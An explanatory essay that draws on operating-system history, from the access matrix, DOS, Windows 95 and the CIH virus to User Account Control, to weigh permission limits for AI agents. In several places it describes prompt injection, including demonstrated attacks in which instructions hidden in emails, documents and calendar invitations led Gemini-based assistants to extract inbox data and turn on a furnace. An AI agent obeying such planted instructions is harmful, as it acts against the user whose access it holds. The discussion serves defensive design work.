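# Superuser privilege and AI agent permissions: what the end of all-or-nothing access in operating systems shows

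## What a superuser is and how an AI agent comes to have a user's powers

A superuser is an account or program that a computer's access checks do not restrict. It is called root on Unix systems, such as Linux and macOS, and Windows users loosely call it an administrator. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. It may read files, run commands, send mail or change records in an online service. Many agents have all the permissions of the person who starts them. Krebs on Security (2026) described a wave of such programs with access to their users' files and online accounts, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on its owner's computer. Operating system designers faced a similar situation decades ago, when any program on a personal computer could do anything to it, and they have been dividing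 up that power ever since. Their experience is relevant to what permissions an agent should have, though how relevant is debatable.

### Accounts, processes and the access matrix

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and shares it among other programs. A process is a running program. A user account is the system's record of an entity that can own files and hold permissions, usually a person but sometimes a service such as a backup program. When a person logs in, the system checks a password, starts a process for the session and labels that process with the account's identity. Any process the session then starts normally gets a copy of the label. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" to mean the person, account or agent that the label identifies, which receives the permissions and is accountable for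 the process's actions.

The label matters because an ordinary process can open a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel runs in the processor's privileged state. Other programs run in the unprivileged state and cannot reach the disk directly, so they have to send the kernel a request. The kernel reads the label on the requesting process, checks what that account may do with the file, and grants or refuses the request. A process with root's label also has to make a request, but the kernel skips nearly all of the check.

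The standard picture of these rules comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each principal (Lampson's word was "domain"), a column for each resource, and in each cell the actions that the principal may perform on the resource. Here is a small piece of the matrix for a laptop that two people share:

| | Dana's budget | Dana's mail token | Sam's photos | System settings |
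|---|---|---|---|---|
| dana | read, write | read, write | none | read |
| sam | none | none | read, write | read |
| root | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

Root's row has every cell filled. Root can also edit the table, for instance by giving Sam's account access to Dana's budget. No real system stores the table in this form, since most of its cells would be empty. Ordinary systems store it one column at a time, by attaching to each file a list of the accounts that may use it.

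That storage method helps explain why the rows are so broad. A list attached to a file has to name whoever is on it, and the names have to stay valid. Accounts last for years, while processes start and end all day. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that systems of this kind therefore group a person's processes under that person's account. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no such system that gave each process its own row.

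The matrix itself does not require this. Lampson's rows could represent programs as well as people, and he thought they should. Protection began as a way to keep one user's malice or mistakes from hurting other users, who might lose data, have it copied, or find the machine too busy to serve them. Lampson observed that all these reasons for protection apply equally to programs.

### Four design principles

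Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Four of them come up repeatedly when designers try to limit what each user or program can do.

Least privilege is the rule that every user and program should have only the permissions its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of accidents, because a program with few permissions can do little damage when it goes wrong. They also noted that the rule makes misuse of a permission easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have been responsible.

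Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should start by allowing no access and list only what it permits. This makes an administrator's mistakes easier to notice. Forgetting to grant a permission that somebody needs stops something from working and soon brings a complaint, while a failure to forbid a harmful action may go unnoticed for years because nobody attempts that action in normal use.

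Complete mediation means checking every access to every resource, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

Psychological acceptability requires a mechanism to be easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit, and to match their own idea of what they are protecting. Someone who must translate that idea into an unfamiliar notation will make errors. A system's design can satisfy the other three principles and still protect very little if users switch the protection off.

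Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings. A design that violates one needs closer examination but is not necessarily a bad design. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, whereas complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### The parts of an agent

The language model inside an agent has no permissions of its own. It takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around it, the host, turns some of that text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The host gives the model definitions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, to use one of them, for example to read a particular file. The host executes the call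 and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. A long task can take hundreds of rounds.

Some tools act on the host's own machine. Others act on an online service, for which the host usually needs a token, a string that gives its holder access. A token's scope is the set of actions it allows, which might be only reading a calendar or everything the account's owner can do. Any program that copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it.

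The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that programs called MCP servers use to offer tools to agents and receive their tool calls. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. They also cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machine they are on.

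### A text editor and an agent on the same laptop

Suppose Dana wants to correct one figure in her budget. She can start a text editor or an agent from her own account. The system labels either process "dana", so both use her row in the matrix rather than rows of their own. Both can read the budget, every other document she owns, and the file in which her mail program keeps its token. (This example assumes an ordinary program on an ordinary desktop account. Some systems, especially phones, restrict individual programs more tightly.) Nearly everything in the row is excess permission, meaning permission that somebody has granted but the task does not need.

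The editor's excess powers seldom matter, provided it isn't malicious and has no serious bugs. Its programmers decided in advance what it does, and Dana chooses the file by clicking on it.

Dana types a request to the agent, and the model works out at run time what steps it requires. It might open the budget at once, or it might search her folders for other versions, read last month's mail to find out which figure is right, and then write to her accountant to confirm. Each step could be sensible, but no programmer wrote that sequence down, so inspecting the host's code beforehand would not have revealed which of Dana's permissions the agent would use. What the agent reads along the way also affects what it does next. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent obeys text from a document or message as if its user had written it.

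The kernel allows all of this because the files are Dana's and the process has Dana's label. Miller and colleagues call such power ambient authority. A program has it because of who runs it, and does not have to name or request it for each action. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves when the right person walks up. A Unix program asks to open a file by supplying the file's name, without presenting a credential. When the agent opens the mail token instead of the budget, it makes the same kind of request under the same label, so nothing in the request marks it as a mistake.

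The agent doesn't need root for any of this. Dana's own row already includes her documents and the means of getting into her mail. Root would add access to Sam's photos and the power to change the system settings. Losing the settings would be a nuisance, but Dana could reinstall them.

The tokens also give the agent access beyond the laptop. Each online service keeps its own access matrix, and Dana's token grants whatever permissions in her row fall within the token's scope. An agent that can read the token file can therefore act as Dana in her mailbox, with or without administrator rights. If the same folder holds a token for her employer's servers, the agent can act as Dana there too, on data that was never on the laptop and that the laptop's kernel cannot protect.

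### The comparison as an argument

People who liken today's agents to the programs of early personal computers usually want to draw a practical conclusion. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Operating systems that gave every program unrestricted access failed to protect their users, and limiting the access helped.
2. Today's agents are like those programs in the respects that caused the failure.
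3. So agents should get limited permissions, each for one kind of action on named resources.

Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares AI agents to Windows 95, which let any program do anything to any data on the machine. That freedom attracted developers but also let viruses flourish, and the essay argues that agents are insecure "for precisely the same reason". Its evidence includes 14 attacks on assistants that used Google's Gemini model, demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference. The researchers hid instructions in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations, and got the assistants to take information from an inbox, connect the victim to a video call, and turn on a furnace.

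When the essay appeared, its author knew of no such attack outside controlled tests, apart from some research papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers for praise. The essay pointed out that viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale. Criminals took an interest in agents sooner. By February 2026, *History Repeats* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode about OpenClaw, could report 341 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for the agent. They spread a data-stealing program called Atomic Stealer. Wilson compared the situation to the early internet, where trust was the default. The add-ons are closer to traditional malware than to the Gemini attacks, because they can do harm without deceiving a model, but they exploit the same broad permissions.

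The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. An agent on an ordinary account does share the old programs' main defect, which is that it has far more access than its job requires and doesn't have to ask for it. But it differs in two ways. The first is that a Windows 95 program could overwrite the operating system, while an agent without administrator rights generally cannot. This difference matters little on a laptop with one owner, for the reasons shown in Dana's case.

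The other, more fundamental difference is in who chooses the action. With the editor, Dana both wanted the change and chose the file. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the person who requests a task, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. A system that checks only the account on the label cannot determine whether Dana wanted this particular action.

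Saltzer and Schroeder's case for least privilege applies to any program that can go wrong, so there is still a case for limiting agents even if the comparison with Windows 95 is poor. The history of operating systems can add evidence about which limits worked in everyday use.

Second Thoughts qualifies its own comparison. In 1995 computer scientists already knew how to build a secure operating system, and Microsoft's difficulty was moving programs and users over to one. Of building a secure AI system, the essay says, "We don't know how to do that", even in principle. The secure agent designs others had published by the time the essay appeared either severely restricted what an agent could be used for or made attacks harder without ruling them out.

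This is a stronger argument against hoping for a model that nobody can fool than against limiting what a fooled model can reach, because the kernel's check does not depend on the model's judgment. If the agent had its own row containing only the budget, with no tokens or network access, an attacker who completely deceived it could spoil the budget but reach nothing else, unless the system itself had a flaw. As early as 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that a person responsible for valuable information might take on a second principal, without access to that information, when using the computer for something else.

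The old designs help less in deciding what to put in the row. An editor's developers can list what it needs when they write it, but what an agent needs depends on a task Dana hasn't typed yet. If the task is to answer her mail, the row has to include permission to read messages from strangers and to send replies, and a deceived agent can misuse both.

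## DOS and Windows 95: systems in which every program could do anything

The case for limiting agents starts from the historical premise that operating systems with unrestricted programs failed to protect their users. Most of the evidence comes from two families of Microsoft systems. DOS ran most personal computers in the 1980s. Windows 95 and its successors, Windows 98 and Windows Me, kept parts of DOS underneath and served home users until Windows XP replaced them in 2001. DOS had no protection at all, while Windows 95 had a fair amount with large gaps, though people often describe it as having none.

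### What DOS checked

The IBM PC of 1981, for which Microsoft supplied DOS, had a processor that ran all code with the same privileges, so a game could execute any instruction that the operating system could. DOS therefore could not have restricted programs even if its designers had wanted it to. Programs usually opened files through DOS because that saved their programmers work, but they could also send commands straight to the disk drive. They could write to any memory address, including those that held DOS itself.

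DOS didn't store any information on the disk that a permission check could use, either. It recorded each file's name, size and date, plus a few marks such as "read-only", which any program could remove, but it didn't record an owner. DOS had no accounts and no login. Drawn as an access matrix, DOS had a single row with every cell filled, and whatever program was running used that row.

### What Windows 95 checked

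Windows 95 needed a newer processor that had separate privileged and unprivileged states and could give each program its own set of memory addresses. Microsoft's *Overview of the Windows 95 Virtual Address Space Layout* (1995) explains how the system divided up the four gigabytes of addresses available to a program, which the processor translated into locations in a much smaller physical memory. Each program written for the new 32-bit system had nearly two gigabytes of private addresses that other programs could not touch. All programs shared another gigabyte, and any of them could change its contents, which included older 16-bit programs and parts of Windows. According to the same document, ordinary programs could not reach the top gigabyte, which held the core of the system and its drivers, and 32-bit programs could not reach the lowest four megabytes, where DOS programs and drivers ran.

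Andrew Schulman, a programmer who wrote a critical book about Windows 95, tested claims of this kind. One of his programs tried to write to a million random addresses, putting back the value already at each one to avoid doing damage. About 10,700 attempts succeeded on Windows 95 with six DOS windows open, and about 50 on Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses. Some successes are expected, because a program has to be able to change its own memory, and 50 in a million corresponds to only about 200 kilobytes. On Windows 95, between 25 and 60 megabytes were writable. This memory included pieces of the file cache, the code of the disk drivers, and the interrupt table, which lists the code the processor runs when an event such as a key press interrupts it.

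Schulman and Microsoft contradict each other about the system's own memory. The CIH virus later worked by changing the interrupt table from inside an ordinary program, which shows that Schulman was right, at least about the table.

Files had less protection than memory. Windows 95 stored them much as DOS had, without owners or access lists, so the system had no basis for refusing one program and allowing another. The login box did little to protect them. According to Microsoft's *Technical Notes for the Logon Process*, a computer with several user profiles showed the box so that it could load the right person's settings. Someone without the password could press Escape and use the computer anyway, unless an administrator had set a policy requiring a valid network login.

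Access lists did exist for people connecting from another computer. As Microsoft's *Using User-Level Security* describes, the owner of a shared folder could list the users and groups allowed in and give each read-only or full access. Dana could therefore let Sam read her budget over an office network without letting him change it, but any game she ran on her own machine could erase the file.

### What Windows NT checked from 1993

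Microsoft already had a system with the missing checks: Windows NT, first released as version 3.1 in 1993, two years before Windows 95. NT labeled each process with an access token, which recorded the account's identity, groups and special rights. On disks in NT's own format, each file had an owner and an access list, which the kernel checked against the token. Johansson, in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, calls NT 3.1 a radical departure because it let people work without administrator rights. In Windows 95, 98 and Me, every user had the same rights.

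| Check | DOS | Windows 95, 98 and Me | Windows NT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a program from accidentally overwriting another program's memory | no | mostly, for 32-bit programs | yes |
| Stops an ordinary program from overwriting the system's memory | no | in part | yes |
| Gives local files owners and access lists | no | no | yes, on disks in NT's format |
| Requires a login to use the machine | no | only with a network policy | yes |
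| Limits what people can reach over a network | not in DOS itself | yes, for shared folders and printers | yes |

### Why the open design made sense and why it lasted

Lampson's list of reasons for protection began with other users, but an early PC usually had only one user. Its owner put in a floppy disk and ran one program at a time, with no network connection. The main remaining danger was a faulty program, and the owner could restart the machine. The cheapest IBM PC also came with only 16 kilobytes of memory, and code that checked programs' requests would have used some of it.

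By 1995 processors could enforce limits, but memory was still a constraint. Microsoft sold Windows 95 as able to run in four megabytes, while the first version of NT needed twelve. Schulman suspected that the four-megabyte target was why parts of the system's core sat in the exposed memory that DOS used. In March 1995 Microsoft promised power and robustness "on today's average PC platform", which would have struggled to run NT.

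The software people already owned was a harder obstacle. Second Thoughts points out that closing off access would have broken thousands of programs with millions of users. Some DOS programs needed the whole computer to themselves, and Microsoft's *Windows 95 Architecture Components* describes a special mode for them, in which Windows let no other program compete for the machine. Even NT's designers had to work around what existing programs did. NT makes users press Ctrl-Alt-Delete before logging in because ordinary programs cannot intercept that combination, which stops them from passing off a fake login box as the real one. An engineer's comment on Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)* (2005) explains that the company picked it because no existing program used it. Programmers had avoided the combination because DOS users expected it to restart the computer,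 but some program already used each of the alternatives, such as Ctrl-Alt-Space.

Speed also mattered, especially for games, but a program could draw quickly without controlling the whole machine. Microsoft (1995) introduced a function, available on both Windows 95 and NT, that let programs send pictures almost directly to video memory. The system provided this one specific route to the hardware because developers had a good reason to want it. But old games that took over the machine still needed the old system, as did many devices whose drivers did not run on NT.

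Home users got NT's design with Windows XP in 2001, though most used it from administrator accounts. The assumption that a home computer had no network had stopped being true well before then. *911 Worm* (2000), an April notice from CERT/CC, the security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, described a program that spread between Windows 98 computers through unprotected shared folders. The program did not work properly on NT.

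### The CIH virus

CIH was a virus, which is code that copies itself into other programs. A student in Taiwan wrote it, and it reached antivirus companies in June 1998. Newspapers called it "Chernobyl" because its most common version did its damage on April 26, the anniversary of the nuclear accident. In Virus Bulletin (1998), Richard Wang of the antivirus company Sophos explained how it worked.

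Suppose Dana starts an infected game on Windows 98. The virus's code runs first, in the unprivileged state, like the rest of the game. It changes an entry in the interrupt table and triggers that interrupt, so the processor runs the virus's code in the privileged state. The virus can now do whatever the operating system can. It inserts itself into the part of the system that opens files, and from then on it infects other programs as Dana opens them. It hides its copies in unused gaps inside the program files, so the files don't get longer. The game then starts as usual.

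On the chosen date the virus overwrote the first megabyte of each hard disk with meaningless data. It also attacked the firmware, the code on a motherboard chip that starts the computer before any operating system loads. Changing one byte was enough to damage the firmware, because the chip could only be rewritten in blocks of 128 bytes and the other 127 were lost. A computer with damaged firmware wouldn't start. If its maker had soldered the chip in place, the owner probably needed a new motherboard.

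The firmware attack depended on a second permissive default, set by hardware manufacturers rather than Microsoft. Many motherboards had a switch that blocked writing to the chip. Wang reported that manufacturers often shipped machines with writing enabled to make updates easier, and that some had left the switch out to save money. Setting the switch to block writing would have protected the firmware but not the disks.

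Trend Micro's *PE_CIH.1003* notes that the virus "does not exploit any vulnerability". CIH didn't need to, because Windows 95 and 98 left the table open to every program. Windows NT did not, and it is a useful comparison because it used the same format for program files. Indiana University's *What is the CIH virus, and how do I remove it?* lists NT programs among those the virus could infect, but CIH could function only on Windows 95, 98 and Me.

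A virus written for NT and started from Dana's ordinary account could not have reached the firmware, but it could still have deleted her documents, as an agent on that account can.

Avoiding dubious software only partly protected users. Pirated games spread the CIH virus around the world, but according to F-Secure's *Virus:DOS/CIH*, it also shipped in a Yamaha update for a CD recorder, on the cover discs of at least three European games magazines, and on a batch of new IBM computers.

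### How many computers CIH damaged

Estimates range from several hundred thousand computers to sixty million, partly because people count different things. CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia*, an Associated Press report from the week of the attack, said that Turkey and South Korea each reported 300,000 computers damaged. Allbritton (1999), in *Hi-tech virus hits Asia*, gave the same figures for computers infected. An infected computer was not damaged if its owner removed the virus in time or left the machine off on the day of the attack. Reports for China ranged from 7,600 to 100,000 computers.

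Kaspersky, an antivirus company, later put the number of computers damaged worldwide at about half a million. The Washington Post, quoted in Linux Today's *Chernobyl virus wipes out Windows computers worldwide*, put it at more than 600,000. Indiana University mentions an estimate of up to a million in Korea alone. That estimate may come from an industry guess in the CBS News report that the virus had affected up to 15 percent of Korean computers. The Korean government's figure of 300,000 was nearly 4 percent of the country's computers, so 15 percent would be a little over a million.

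Second Thoughts repeats a figure of sixty million computers, which is hard to believe. That is more than the 50 million computers that an expert in Allbritton's article counted in the United States, and about a hundred times the damage estimated by people who followed the outbreak. A safer figure is several hundred thousand damaged computers, or possibly a million or more if the high Korean estimate is right.

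The same expert put the number affected in the United States at about 10,000, or 0.02 percent, against nearly 4 percent in South Korea. The virus exploited the same openness in both countries, so openness cannot explain why the rate was nearly two hundred times higher in South Korea. CBS News attributed the light American damage to antivirus programs and prepared users. Those users had had ten months' warning. Antivirus software could evidently prevent much of the damage from a virus that antivirus companies had already studied, even on a system that did not restrict what programs could do.

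### Malicious programs, accidents and dependence

CIH was malicious, but honest mistakes could also do damage in open systems. Schulman found that a single line typed in a DOS window, which filled the lowest 64 kilobytes of memory with zeros, crashed Windows 95 and lost the unsaved work in every other program. Switching on the Windows "Protection" setting for DOS programs made no difference. A programmer's mistake could do the same. A stray write to the file cache might be worse than a crash, because Windows could later save the damaged data to disk as if it were correct.

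Memory protection prevents most such accidents and is a comparatively easy fix. A write to another program's private memory is almost always an error, so the system can block it regardless of what either program is for. Malicious programs are harder to stop because they can do harm through normal operations, such as deleting files. The system can distinguish a permitted deletion from a forbidden one only if somebody has decided beforehand which files the program may delete.

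Dependence on this access grew without anyone doing anything wrong. Programmers used whatever access was available, and their customers came to rely on the results. Schulman, after showing how dangerous the writable memory was, offered sample programs that used it and told developers that it had "some interesting possibilities" for doing what would otherwise be impossible. If a company later adds a check, customers still depend on the programs it breaks, and they complain to that company.

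### Whether these systems failed

DOS and Windows 95 succeeded as products. They ran the programs people wanted on cheap computers, and their openness helped attract developers, who could write a disk utility or a game without having to persuade Microsoft to provide the access it needed. For a single owner in 1981, protection would have used scarce memory and prevented little harm.

Windows 95 fell short of Microsoft's own standard. Schulman quotes the company's claim that if one program went down, "everything continues to run", and his one-line crash shows that this was false. It is less fair to blame the system for failing to protect one local user's files from another user, since Microsoft never claimed that it would. Microsoft had a design in 1993 that would have stopped the CIH virus, but it sold home users a different one for eight years. It had real reasons for doing so, but most of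 the people who lost their disks in April 1999 had no part in weighing them.

The delay also made the eventual repair harder. Developers kept writing programs for Windows 95 on the assumption of full access, and each of these might malfunction when its user moved to NT and tried to work without administrator rights.

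## Windows NT to Windows 11: moving users off administrator rights

The accounts and access lists that Windows XP brought to home computers made little difference to how people worked. Soon after Windows Vista came out in 2007, Johansson put the share of Windows users who ran with administrator rights at over 90 percent. Their browsers, games and mail programs therefore had administrator rights too, and malware that took over any one of them could change the whole system. Microsoft's two main attempts to end the habit are User Account Control (UAC), which arrived with Vista, and Administrator Protection, which it is now adding to Windows 11. Both let people keep an administrator account while most of their programs run without its powers.

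### Why people used Windows XP as administrators

The first account on a Windows XP computer was an administrator account, because someone had to be able to install software and change settings. The owner could create a standard account, which lacks administrator rights, for daily work, but few people did because programs broke when run from one. *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, 2005) cited a Microsoft list of 188 programs that needed administrator rights. The problem affected children playing a Bob the Builder game, people filing their taxes with TurboTax, and Microsoft's own developers.

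A single program that failed without administrator rights could push its user into running everything as an administrator. The error messages often gave the wrong reason for the failure. Diablo II, an action game, reported an empty CD drive to players on standard accounts. Users who worked out the real cause could run each such program from a separate administrator account, but this was tedious because there were so many.

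To find out what these programs needed the rights for, Chen and colleagues modified the XP kernel to run some checks twice. When a check succeeded for an administrator, the kernel repeated it as if the account were not an administrator's, and logged the request if the second check failed. Refused requests alone would not have shown what the programs needed, because Windows routinely refuses requests without anyone noticing. In two hours of ordinary office work on one machine, it refused about 79,000 requests made with administrator rights. The second check reduced the two-hour trace to about 2,300 suspect requests. Traces of a single program's startup contained a few dozen at most.

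They then tested the log by running the program from a standard account while the modified kernel let the logged requests through. If the program worked, the log contained every cause of the failure, at least for the parts of the program they had used.

They tried this on eight programs and found three kinds of cause. One was that programs kept information in places that only administrators could change. Starting the Bob the Builder game involved 4,002 checks, of which the kernel logged 15, and the problem was traced to a single entry in the registry, the Windows database of settings. The game stored its settings in the part of the registry for the whole machine, when it could have used the part for each user.

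Other programs combined an action suitable for anyone with one that only an administrator should perform. Double-clicking the clock on the XP desktop opened a window that people used as a calendar to look up dates, but that could also set the system clock. Users without the right to change the time therefore couldn't open it.

TurboTax had the third kind of problem, requiring rights it did not appear to use. It checked whether the user was an administrator and would not run otherwise. When Chen and colleagues made that one check succeed, they could complete a tax form and print it from a standard account. They suspected that the developers had added the check as a quick answer to privacy concerns, since an administrator can read every user's files anyway.

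Chen and colleagues saw an argument for administrator rights in only two of the eight cases. One was a program for connecting to a company network, which switched over every user's connections. The other was the power settings, where one person's choice of when to turn off the disks could interrupt another person's programs. Because the eight programs were hand-picked, we can't use them to estimate how much Windows software had a good reason to require administrator rights. But they show that a program's failure without those rights is poor evidence that its job requires them.

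### How User Account Control works

Microsoft could not simply take administrator accounts away from people whose software depended on them. UAC instead made elevation, a temporary rise from ordinary to administrator rights, part of using a single account. Suppose Dana has the first account on a new Vista computer and wants to install a photo program:

1. When she logs in, Windows creates two access tokens for her account. One carries the rights of a standard account and the other carries full administrator rights.
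2. Her desktop starts with the standard access token. The programs she opens get copies of it, so they cannot change the system.
3. She starts the installer, which needs administrator rights. Windows dims the screen and shows an approval prompt, a question asking her to allow or refuse something before it happens. The prompt names the program and, if the publisher has signed it, the publisher.
4. If she approves, Windows starts the installer with the full access token. Her other programs keep the standard one.

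The dimmed screen in the third step is called the secure desktop. Its background is a gray picture of Dana's desktop, but the screen belongs to the system, and her programs cannot draw on it. A malicious program therefore cannot cover the publisher's name on the prompt with "Microsoft".

Dana now has two rows in the access matrix, and her programs use the smaller one unless she says otherwise. The larger row is as broad as before. Her approval applies to a whole program rather than a particular action, so even if the installer needs to write to only one folder, it can change anything an administrator can until it exits.

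Sam has a standard account on the same computer, so he has no second access token. If he starts the installer, Windows prompts him for an administrator's password, which Dana can type. Microsoft calls this "over the shoulder" elevation.

UAC also included changes that users hardly noticed. Russinovich's main example in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* is the time zone. XP required administrator rights even to look at the time zone, because it did not distinguish the zone from the system time. A wrong system time can cause security problems, while the zone only affects how Windows displays the time. Vista separated the two, so companies could give standard accounts to employees who traveled.

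Another change helped old programs that saved their settings in the wrong place, as the Bob the Builder game did. When such a program tried to write to the machine's part of the registry, Vista silently redirected the change to a copy belonging to the user. The program could then run as before without getting the access it had requested.

### What Microsoft measured in 2008

*User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008) reports data that Microsoft collected from Vista users who agreed to send it. Fathi was then the vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows. The data suggest that the prompts affected developers and users in very different ways.

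Excluding machines in companies and in families using parental controls, 75 percent of machines had only one account, an administrator account. In Vista's first months, its users ran 775,312 different programs and tasks that caused a prompt. By August 2008 the number had fallen 78 percent, to 168,149. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from half at first to 33 percent after Vista's first major update. A session lasted from login to logout, or at most 24 hours.

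Fathi credits developers with much of the fall in prompts, since many had changed their programs to work without administrator rights. He attributes some of it to people installing software and adjusting settings mostly when a computer is new, which would have made prompts rarer even if no developer had changed anything. The data do not separate the two effects.

Microsoft was slower than other companies to fix its own software. Windows caused about 40 percent of all prompts. Of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts, 17 were parts of Windows when Vista came out and 29 were after the update, partly because other companies had reduced the prompts from their programs. People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often got two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

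The figures for users were less encouraging. People using administrator accounts at home approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after the update. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose 95 of every 100 prompts come from harmless programs that the user has just deliberately started. Someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 95, while someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100. A rate of 91 percent is therefore compatible with careful users, careless users or a mixture. Telling these apart would require knowing how often people approved the harmful requests, which Fathi does not report. The same caution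 applies to the high approval rates of people who supervise AI agents.

The laboratory result is better evidence, because a person who doesn't know why a prompt appeared can hardly have judged whether to allow it. It also suggests that the wording was partly to blame, since 83 percent of participants could explain the prompt when Microsoft tested new designs that asked a clearer question and showed where a file had come from. Explaining a prompt is a lower standard than refusing the right ones, though, and Fathi gives no result for refusals.

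Independent researchers also found that few people understood the arrangement. In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 users of Vista and Windows 7 about how they handled accounts and prompts. All 45 used an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69 percent did not use UAC correctly, and 91 percent were unaware of the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator one. Participants mainly knew that standard accounts restricted what people could do. The sample is small, but the results are so one-sided that a larger study would be unlikely to reverse them.

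Saltzer and Schroeder said that a protection mechanism should match its users' idea of what they are protecting. User Account Control (UAC) did badly by this standard because it made users decide when a program should have administrator rights, and most of them had no clear idea what those rights were.

### Why Microsoft did not call UAC a security boundary

Many people assumed that the UAC prompt would stop malware from getting administrator rights without permission. Microsoft encouraged this assumption in its security guide for Vista, which, as Johansson complained, presented UAC as the main defense against malware.

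Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says the company originally wanted a security boundary between ordinary and elevated programs, meaning that it would treat any way through the separation as a flaw to be fixed. Microsoft gave up that goal because such a boundary would have made Windows harder to use and broken existing programs.

The prompt was part of the difficulty because it could show little more than a file name for a program without a publisher's signature. A user might therefore approve a malicious file that had replaced a genuine one. Requiring signatures would have blocked many older programs.

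Running both kinds of program under one account caused a deeper problem. Dana expects a program to keep her settings when she runs it with administrator rights, so elevated programs read the same personal settings as ordinary ones. Malware running as an ordinary program can therefore change the settings an elevated program reads. The separation also applied only on Dana's own computer. If her account had administrator rights on another machine, her ordinary programs could use those rights over the network without a prompt.

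As a result, Microsoft did not consider a UAC bypass a security vulnerability in itself. *Windows Administrator Protection*, a January 2026 analysis by Google's security research team Project Zero, says that fixing these bypasses was not a priority. A public collection listed 81 bypass techniques. Microsoft had closed some, but others still worked on the latest version of Windows 11.

Russinovich justified the elevation prompt mainly as a convenience rather than a barrier to malware, writing that "the primary purpose of elevation is not security." Without it, people would have had to switch to an administrator account to install anything, and he expected that most would never switch back. Developers could then have kept assuming that everyone was an administrator. Johansson described a similar intended sequence, in which more people would run with standard rights, developers would adapt their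 programs, prompts would become rare, and users would start to read the few that remained.

### What automatic elevation changed in Windows 7

Windows 7, released in 2009, reduced the number of prompts. By default, an administrator saw one only when a program from outside Windows requested elevation. Many of Windows's own programs got administrator rights automatically if they carried the Windows signature, were in a folder that ordinary programs could not change, and met some further conditions. Users could choose to see every prompt, as in Vista, or turn UAC off.

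Microsoft left some of its own programs off the list. The command prompt, for example, can run any script, so a developer could have used it to get administrator rights without thinking about them. Users also asked for a way to exempt other companies' programs that they ran every day. Russinovich understood their annoyance but thought the risk too high, because developers might have had their installers add their programs to the list instead of fixing them. The repeated prompts were meant to annoy customers enough that they would complain to the program's developer.

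Microsoft, whose own software had caused 29 of the 50 most frequent prompts, had now exempted itself from that pressure. Russinovich argued that the company already had every reason to make Windows work with standard accounts, and that prompts did nothing to encourage it. Windows 7 let standard users do more, such as install optional updates and view the firewall's settings. But users could not tell which automatic elevations were necessary and which ones Microsoft had not yet removed.

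Automatic elevation also let malware misuse an exempt Windows program to get administrator rights without showing the user anything. Russinovich acknowledged this but argued that it left people no less secure, because malware could already get those rights in Vista by waiting for a real elevation or causing one that would fool even a careful user.

Google Project Zero is less forgiving. Windows 7 made it easier to get administrator rights silently than it had been in Vista, where most routes still produced a prompt. Russinovich was right that Vista's prompt could be defeated, but a bypass that needs no approval works even when the user is careful or away from the computer. Malware has since regularly used known bypasses, so the Windows 7 change seems to have mattered in practice.

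### Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection replaces the two access tokens on one account with two accounts, and Dana never logs in to the second. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes how it works. When Dana logs in, she gets an access token without administrator rights. When she starts an installer, Windows asks her to confirm with Windows Hello, its system for signing in with a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then creates an administrator token for a hidden account it has set up for her and gives the token to the installer. It destroys the token when the installer exits. If she runs the installer again the next day, she has to approve it again, and Windows creates a new token.

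The hidden account has its own files and its own part of the registry, so malware among Dana's ordinary programs can no longer influence an elevated program by changing settings that both used to share. Over-the-shoulder elevation also had this advantage, but it required somebody to know the password of a second administrator account, while the hidden account has no password to share or steal.

Administrator Protection also ends automatic elevation. Dana has to approve each elevation, even for Windows's own programs, which brings back some of the prompts that Windows 7 removed.

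| | Windows XP | Vista | Windows 7, default setting | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of an administrator's everyday programs | administrator | standard | standard | standard |
| Account used by elevated programs | user's own | user's own | user's own | hidden second account |
| Approval for Windows's own programs | none | prompt | often none | prompt |
| How an administrator approves | not applicable | click | click | PIN, fingerprint or face |

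The single-use access token limits how long a program has administrator rights, but not what it can do with them. An approved installer can still change any part of the system. Google Project Zero also notes that users cannot necessarily tell from the program named in the prompt what is about to happen. UAC had the same weakness, since users approve a program and have to hope it does what they expect.

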